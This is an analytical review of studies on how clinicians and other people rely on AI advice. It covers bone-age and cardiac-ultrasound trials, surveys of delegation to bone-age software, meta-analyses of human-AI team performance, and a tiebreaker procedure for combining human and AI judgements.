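David Eng of Stanford University led a trial in which radiologists used an AI's bone-age estimates in their ordinary work. *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) reports the results. At six US centres, 93 radiologists read hand X-rays, with 792 assigned at random to be read with the AI's estimate and 739 without it. According to the trial's public registration, Stanford University's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the radiologists knew that the estimate came from AI and had the final say. The researchers compared the signed reports with the average reading of four experts.

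| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Errors of more than 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Errors of more than 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average error fell by about 18 days, far less than it did for the junior doctors in the laboratory studies, probably because these radiologists were already fairly accurate. In an editorial that Ridley quotes, the radiologist David Rubin called the improvement small and unlikely to matter clinically. That seems fair for the average, but the AI also prevented an error of more than a year in about one child in 27, and errors that large are more likely to affect treatment decisions.

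At one centre, accuracy was lower with AI than without it. Radiologists there were more accurate than those elsewhere, and they more often changed accurate AI estimates for the worse. Under-reliance alone can't explain the lower accuracy, because radiologists who ignored the AI would have been as accurate as without it. The radiologists at this centre may have followed the AI in the wrong cases, or the X-rays in the AI group may have been harder by chance.

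The signed reports do not include the radiologists' unaided estimates, so they do not show how far the radiologists relied on the AI. A radiologist who changed the AI's number may still have moved most of the way towards it from their own estimate.

The time saved also depends on how the software fits into the working day. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* describes a commercial bone-age program at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. A check about three months after its introduction found that the program had not saved radiologists a significant amount of time, most likely because they had to send each X-ray to it by hand.

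### The heart-function trial

Unlike the bone-age radiologists, the cardiologists in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) did not know when they were looking at an AI's estimate. They estimated the ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. To measure it, a clinician traces the outline of the chamber on an ultrasound video. Usually a sonographer, who specialises in making these scans, draws the first outline and a cardiologist checks it.

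In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 3,495 scans to start with an outline from either an AI or a sonographer. Ten cardiologists then adjusted the outlines as they saw fit. When asked where each outline had come from, they guessed correctly for 32% of scans, wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest.

| | AI's outline first | Sonographer's outline first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the estimate | 63.2% | 69.4% |
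| Changed it by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Average gap from an earlier cardiologist's reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |

Cardiologists changed most of the AI's estimates, but usually by little. They mostly couldn't tell which estimates came from the AI, so algorithm appreciation probably doesn't explain why they made fewer changes to those. They probably found the AI's outlines closer to what they would have drawn. Their changes also moved the AI's estimates across the 35% threshold, which doctors use when considering implanting a defibrillator, less often than the other estimates (1.3% of scans, compared with 3.1%).

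The last row is the trial's closest measure of error. It shows how far the final estimates differed from a cardiologist's reading of each scan in 2019, when the scans were taken. Those earlier readings could be wrong, but they should have been equally unreliable in both groups, so the smaller gap in the AI group suggests that the AI's outlines led to somewhat better, or at least more consistent, final estimates.

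In both groups, the cardiologist's final estimate differed from the one given by the starting outline by about half as much as it differed from the earlier reading. He et al. attribute this to anchoring. The outline probably influenced the cardiologists, but the trial does not show by how much. Suppose the AI's estimate is 55% and the cardiologist's final answer is 53%. If the cardiologist would have said 53% without the AI, it had no influence. If they would have said 45%, they gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8.

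The data might still show how much weight cardiologists gave the starting estimate on average. A scan could enter the trial only if a sonographer had managed to trace it, so each scan in the AI group should have had both an AI estimate and a sonographer's estimate. The cardiologist saw only the AI's. If the AI also measured the scans in the sonographer group, researchers could test how much more closely the final answers followed the estimate on screen than the hidden one. But no group started from an unmarked scan, so the trial cannot show whether either kind of help was better than none.

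### Newer trials

Recent trials have mostly measured how much work AI saves. In *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers* (2025), Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues had four sonographers in Japan work with and without automatic heart measurements. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) summarises the results from 585 examinations. With AI, an examination took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3, and the sonographers recorded 3.4 times as many measurements and reported less fatigue.

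The AI's values had 90% clinical agreement with those the experts endorsed. If the experts saw the AI's values first, that figure reflects their willingness to accept them as well as the AI's accuracy. Heo and colleagues say AI is changing the expert's job from measuring to verifying, and warn of automation bias where the workload is high. With more than three times as many numbers to check, experts may have less time for each.

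AI measurements also depend on which program a hospital buys. Heo and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Szasz and colleagues, in which commercial AI programs measured the hearts of the same 116 people and differed significantly on 6 of 10 measurements. The programs varied no more than human readers did, but a hospital that uses only one program won't see the variation.

A trial at Cheng Hsin General Hospital in Taipei tests reliance more directly. According to Syfrah's *AI-Assisted Bone Age Assessment* (2025), a copy of the trial's registry entry, six radiologists estimate bone age from 200 X-rays with either the AI's real outputs or the same outputs shuffled at random between children, without knowing that some have been shuffled. The entry, last updated in April 2026, contains no results.

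If radiologists' estimates follow the shuffled numbers, that will be clear evidence of over-reliance, because the numbers are unrelated to the child. But shuffling will often pair a small child's hand with a teenager's bone age, which any radiologist should notice. The trial may therefore provide little evidence of whether they would catch an error of a year or two, which a working program is more likely to make.

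### When advice becomes delegation

BoneXpert, a bone-age program on sale since 2009, was designed to replace the radiologist's estimate. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022) surveyed its European users in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*. They emailed 282 radiologists and received 97 complete replies, from 18 countries. The lead author works for Visiana, which makes BoneXpert.

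A third of respondents said they let the program take over bone-age rating completely. Only 14% said they reviewed its results to make sure the bone age was right, while 60% looked at the X-ray for signs of disease, which does not require estimating the bone age. Another 17% said they no longer looked at the image, so roughly half of those who had handed over the estimate presumably still looked at it for some other reason.

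| How often respondents overrode the program | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 40% |
| In less than 5% of cases | 43% |
| In 5% to 25% of cases | 5% |
| In more than 25% of cases | 4% |
| Didn't know or couldn't answer | 8% |

These override rates are low for people making independent estimates. Thodberg and colleagues give the program's typical difference from a single human rater as 0.63 years. If the differences follow a bell curve, a radiologist who estimated every bone age alone and then looked at the program's answer would differ from it by more than a year in about 11% of cases. Most respondents overrode the program less often than that, so either they seldom made their own estimate or they deferred to the program when the two differed.

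This is not necessarily over-reliance, since Thodberg and colleagues report that the program is more accurate than human raters. But a radiologist who has stopped estimating may not notice when the program is wrong about an unusual child. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* argues that users can't be expected to know the program's limits, so the program has to detect them itself. The program discards any bone that looks unfamiliar or whose estimated age differs too much from the average across the bones, and rejects the X-ray if fewer than eight bones remain. These checks should catch many strange images, but they are less likely to catch an error that shifts all the estimated ages by a similar amount, because the ages would still agree with one another.

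In departments that used the program for no more than 300 analyses a year, 41% of respondents had delegated the estimate to it, compared with 25% in departments that used it more. The difference was barely significant, but it suggests that a heavy workload isn't the only reason people delegate. Radiologists who rarely estimate bone age may trust themselves less.

The survey records what radiologists said they did, and about two-thirds of those invited did not reply. The radiologists were all customers, and 99% of respondents would recommend the program, so the respondents may be unusually satisfied with it. An audit of hospital records could count overrides directly but could not show whether a radiologist who left the number unchanged had checked it.

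### Where radiologists and bone-age software disagree

Researchers can find out where checking matters most by comparing software with radiologists who never saw its answers. *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, November 2026) reports such a comparison from Dresden, between Gleamer's BoneAge program and three paediatric radiologists. The researchers ran the program on 1,516 hand X-rays taken between 2018 and 2023, each already read without AI by one of the radiologists, and grouped the children by the reason for the X-ray.

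| Reason for the X-ray | Children | Average age | Average gap between software and radiologist | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic or hormonal disorder | 1,179 | 10.7 years | 6.6 months | 43.8% |
| Orthopaedic condition | 152 | 13.9 years | 4.1 months | 61.2% |
| Cancer | 185 | 9.2 years | 6.7 months | 40.5% |

Agreement was highest for orthopaedic patients, which may be due to their age rather than their disease. They were the oldest group, and the software's estimates were closer to the radiologists' for older children. Comparing children of the same age across patient groups would show how much of the difference remains.

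Schön and colleagues treat the radiologist's report as the correct answer, so they describe the orthopaedic results as the best. But a disagreement does not show whether the radiologist or the software was wrong. Among 37 children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormonal disorder that can speed up bone maturation, the radiologist and the software gave the same bone age in only 27% of cases. The children were 9.2 years old on average, and the radiologists put their average bone age at 11.0 years and the software at 10.4. The radiologists knew the diagnosis, which may have helped them interpret the bones correctly or led them to expect an advanced bone age.

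The comparison doesn't measure reliance either, because nobody saw the software's answer before deciding. The software and the radiologist differed by more than six months on about 40% of the X-rays, so a radiologist using this program would often have to choose between two answers. Most BoneXpert users said they overrode their program in less than 5% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the programs differ and many radiologists may not think six months is worth correcting. To find out whether radiologists override software where it is least accurate, researchers would need them to record their own estimates before seeing the software's, for children in each disease group. Experts would also need to establish the correct bone age separately.

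## Analyses that pool many studies

Pooled analyses consistently show that people with AI help usually do better than people alone, but on average do worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The largest collection of individual decisions suggests that this is because people mostly keep their own answer when they disagree with an AI, even though the AI is right more often.

### The average over 106 experiments

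Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 370 results from 106 experiments.

The analysis used Hedges' g to compare tasks with different scoring. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the shortfall is about 2.3 points.

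The average of −0.23 is fairly robust. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single result, experiment or paper was left out, and tests found no sign that journals had favoured particular results. The same tests suggested such a bias for the comparison with people alone, so 0.64 may be too high.

But the average effect does not reliably predict the effect on any one task. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the spread that Vaccaro and colleagues report implies that about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and 1.9. People with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone in 44% of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy.

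### Which of the two was stronger

The average depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In the 249 results where the AI did better, people working with it fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, but in the 121 where people did better, people working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They point to an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

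But the pooled pattern could arise even if this explanation were wrong. When people are more accurate than the AI, the better of the two is unaided people, and people with advice usually beat them anyway. When the AI is more accurate, someone who follows it only some of the time will tend to score between their own accuracy and the AI's. The bird result is better evidence of good judgement. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the photographs, so 90% is close to the most that choosing between their answers could achieve.

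### Images and numbers

Vaccaro and colleagues mainly compare decisions, which include numerical estimates, with creative tasks such as writing. On decisions, people working with AI fell 0.27 short of whichever of the two did better alone. On creative tasks they beat it by 0.19, though that difference could be due to chance. The supplement also splits the results by type of answer and type of material.

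| Type of task | Results | Against the better of the two | Against people alone | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 132 | −0.53 | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| Several categories | 180 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Number | 24 | −0.81 | 0.91 | −0.77 |
| Judging images, any kind of answer | 164 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Tasks with numeric answers have the worst result against the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.81), but this probably reflects the strong AI in these few experiments more than the type of answer. People giving numbers with AI help fell almost as far below the AI as below the better of the two, so the AI must nearly always have been the stronger one. They also gained more over unaided people than in any other row. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that estimation leaves more room for complementarity.

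For images, people with AI did about as well as the better of the two working alone, with a difference of 0.07. They beat the AI alone by 0.69, so people must often have been better than these AI systems, all of which date from 2023 or earlier. The 0.07 would probably fall with a stronger AI. The supplement doesn't combine the two splits, so it gives no figure for numerical estimates made from images.

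The effect size for people working with AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 in papers published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a possible sign of progress. Compared with the AI alone, the effect size rose from −0.21 to 0.67 over the same years. But later experiments may just have used tasks on which people were stronger.

Only four results came from experiments that divided the work in advance. In one, an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and left the rest to the person. The pair was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This fits the simulations by Fügener and colleagues, in which dividing the images worked better than giving advice.

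### Newer analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

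The agents may have made mistakes, and the checks on them covered only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments, with different kinds of AI, gave notably similar results. The new analysis has little bearing on the image tasks in earlier sections because it excludes systems that only classify or predict.

Pooled clinical studies have found similar results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The benefit was greater when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using language models did not always do better than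 the model alone.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies of clinicians reading cancer scans with and without AI. With AI, clinicians caught 79% of cancers instead of 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer instead of 82%. These differences are large in practice, but the studies varied so much that the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

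### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

The 2024 average may be discouraging partly because of how researchers design their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies. The typical one had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along.

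People working with AI scored 0.12 higher than the better of the two alone in experiments with feedback and 0.17 lower in those without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, they scored 0.30 higher with feedback and 0.31 lower without it. Explanations may help only if people can find out when to believe them.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, and only 24 results combined it with explanations. Experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways, although adjusting for other features one at a time did not reverse the pattern. The idea is consistent with the experiment by Li and Steyvers, in which people who received feedback learned to correct an AI's misleading confidence within 50 rounds.

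Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many such experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. If so, poor results in those experiments are not evidence that participants reasoned badly. Collins makes a similar point about participants whom the experimenters had misinformed about the AI's accuracy.

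### What people do when the AI disagrees

An average score can't show whether people follow an AI too little or in the wrong cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with ten datasets containing 41,809 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people. Five datasets involve images or video: two of skin lesions, one of deepfake videos, and two from the endoscopy study by Reverberi and colleagues, one for experts and one for non-experts. The rest are mostly text, such as product reviews and criminal records.

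The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with people in about a third of cases and was right in about 62% of those disagreements. People adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

People kept their own answer in 80% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 66% of those where it was wrong. Out of 100 disagreements, they would end up right in about 52, compared with 62 if they had always followed the AI. Only about 43% of their overrides were right, below the 50% threshold that Campagner and colleagues derived for beating a more accurate AI.

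These rates are approximate. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer switching from group averages. In the endoscopy data, some apparent switches may be ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions.

### Willingness and discrimination

Signal detection theory can separate a general reluctance to take advice from an inability to tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues assume that advice that contradicts a person varies in how convincing it seems to them, and that they follow it if it seems convincing enough to pass some threshold. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice.

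If H is the share of right advice that people follow and F the share of wrong advice, then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

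With H at 34% and F at 20%, d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63. If someone with that d′ saw one right and one wrong piece of advice, they would find the right one more convincing about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how 100 disagreements would turn out if discrimination or reluctance changed.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct answers |
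|---|---|---|---|
| People in the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 52 |
| Same discrimination, no reluctance | 58% | 42% | 58 |
| Same discrimination, best threshold | 91% | 82% | 63 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Same reluctance, d′ raised to 1.5 | 55% | 8% | 69 |

People who are this poor at telling when the AI is right from when it is wrong can do hardly better than copy it. To beat it by a useful margin, they would have to get better at spotting its mistakes.

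These figures come from averages, and the datasets varied widely. On hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following the AI more often would have helped a lot. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their reluctance to follow the AI was already close to neutral, and only getting better at telling good advice from bad would have made much difference.

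### Answering separately, with a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not showing anyone the AI's answer. In what they call a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person's answer decides the case.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 77% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases:

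| First person | AI | Cases | Second person needed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 53.9 | No | 53.9 |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1 | Yes | 11.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 23.1 | Yes | 16.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.9 | No | 0 |

The procedure is right about 81% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI. It uses an average of 1.39 human judgements per case. A majority vote of three people would be right 78% of the time and use an average of 2.42 judgements per case, even if the third person answered only when the first two disagreed.

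Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, so their errors are not independent. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. When the measured rates are used instead of assuming independence, the procedure's expected accuracy is about 77%, the same as the AI's alone.

By the formulas above, the tiebreakers' d′ is about 0.48, only slightly higher than the 0.43 of people who saw the advice. Their c is about −0.31, compared with 0.63 for people who saw the advice. The procedure therefore seems to work better than advice mostly because it removes people's reluctance to give up their own answer, and much less because people detect the AI's errors better.

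### Measured gains and costs

The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. The results for images and video were:

| Dataset | Gain over advice, in points | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 33% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | 35% |
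| Colon growths, experts | 2.2 | 20% |
| Colon growths, non-experts | 1.1 | 25% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 42% |

The gains for the 20 dermatologists and the non-expert endoscopists could be due to chance.

The comparison also favours the procedure, because it can call on two people while the advised person works alone. A fairer test would give two people the AI's advice and let the second settle any case where the first had overridden it. The researchers also paired up answers that people had already given, so no one in these datasets acted as a tiebreaker. Someone who knows a case is disputed might take more care over it.

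When the AI was wrong, the procedure gave the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice did. That could outweigh a higher average accuracy in settings where the AI's mistakes are especially harmful.

Results also depend on who breaks the tie. The procedure did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tiebreaker was a weak performer, and 6 to 17 points better when the tiebreaker was a strong one. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for disputed cases. The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used as tiebreaks, so some of the strong performers were just lucky.

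The procedure did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. All three losses were on hotel reviews, where the tiebreaker was right 51% of the time, little better than chance. But three of the 11 wins were against people who saw only highlighted words or examples, not the AI's answer, so they don't show that the procedure beats advice.

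An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the procedure on six datasets, including skin lesions and deepfakes. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets. The paper's calculations show that the procedure can beat both the AI and the vote only when people and the AI are about equally accurate and their errors don't coincide too much. As AI systems improve, wanting a person to approve every decision will be a stronger reason to use the procedure than accuracy.

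### Applying this to numerical estimates

All the data on the tiebreaker come from yes-or-no decisions, and only 24 of the 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis involve numbers. A person and an AI counting a crowd will almost never give the same figure, so the procedure would need a rule for how large a gap to treat as a disagreement. The second person's count would probably match neither of the first two, so the procedure would also need a rule for choosing the final figure, such as taking the middle of the three.

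Because the estimates are numbers, a computer can also average the person's estimate with the AI's, which keeps the two judgements separate and needs no second person. In the earlier crowd example, the best weighted average is more accurate than either the person or the AI. A fair test for estimation would set the weights on other images, then compare the weighted average with the final estimates of people who saw the AI's figure.
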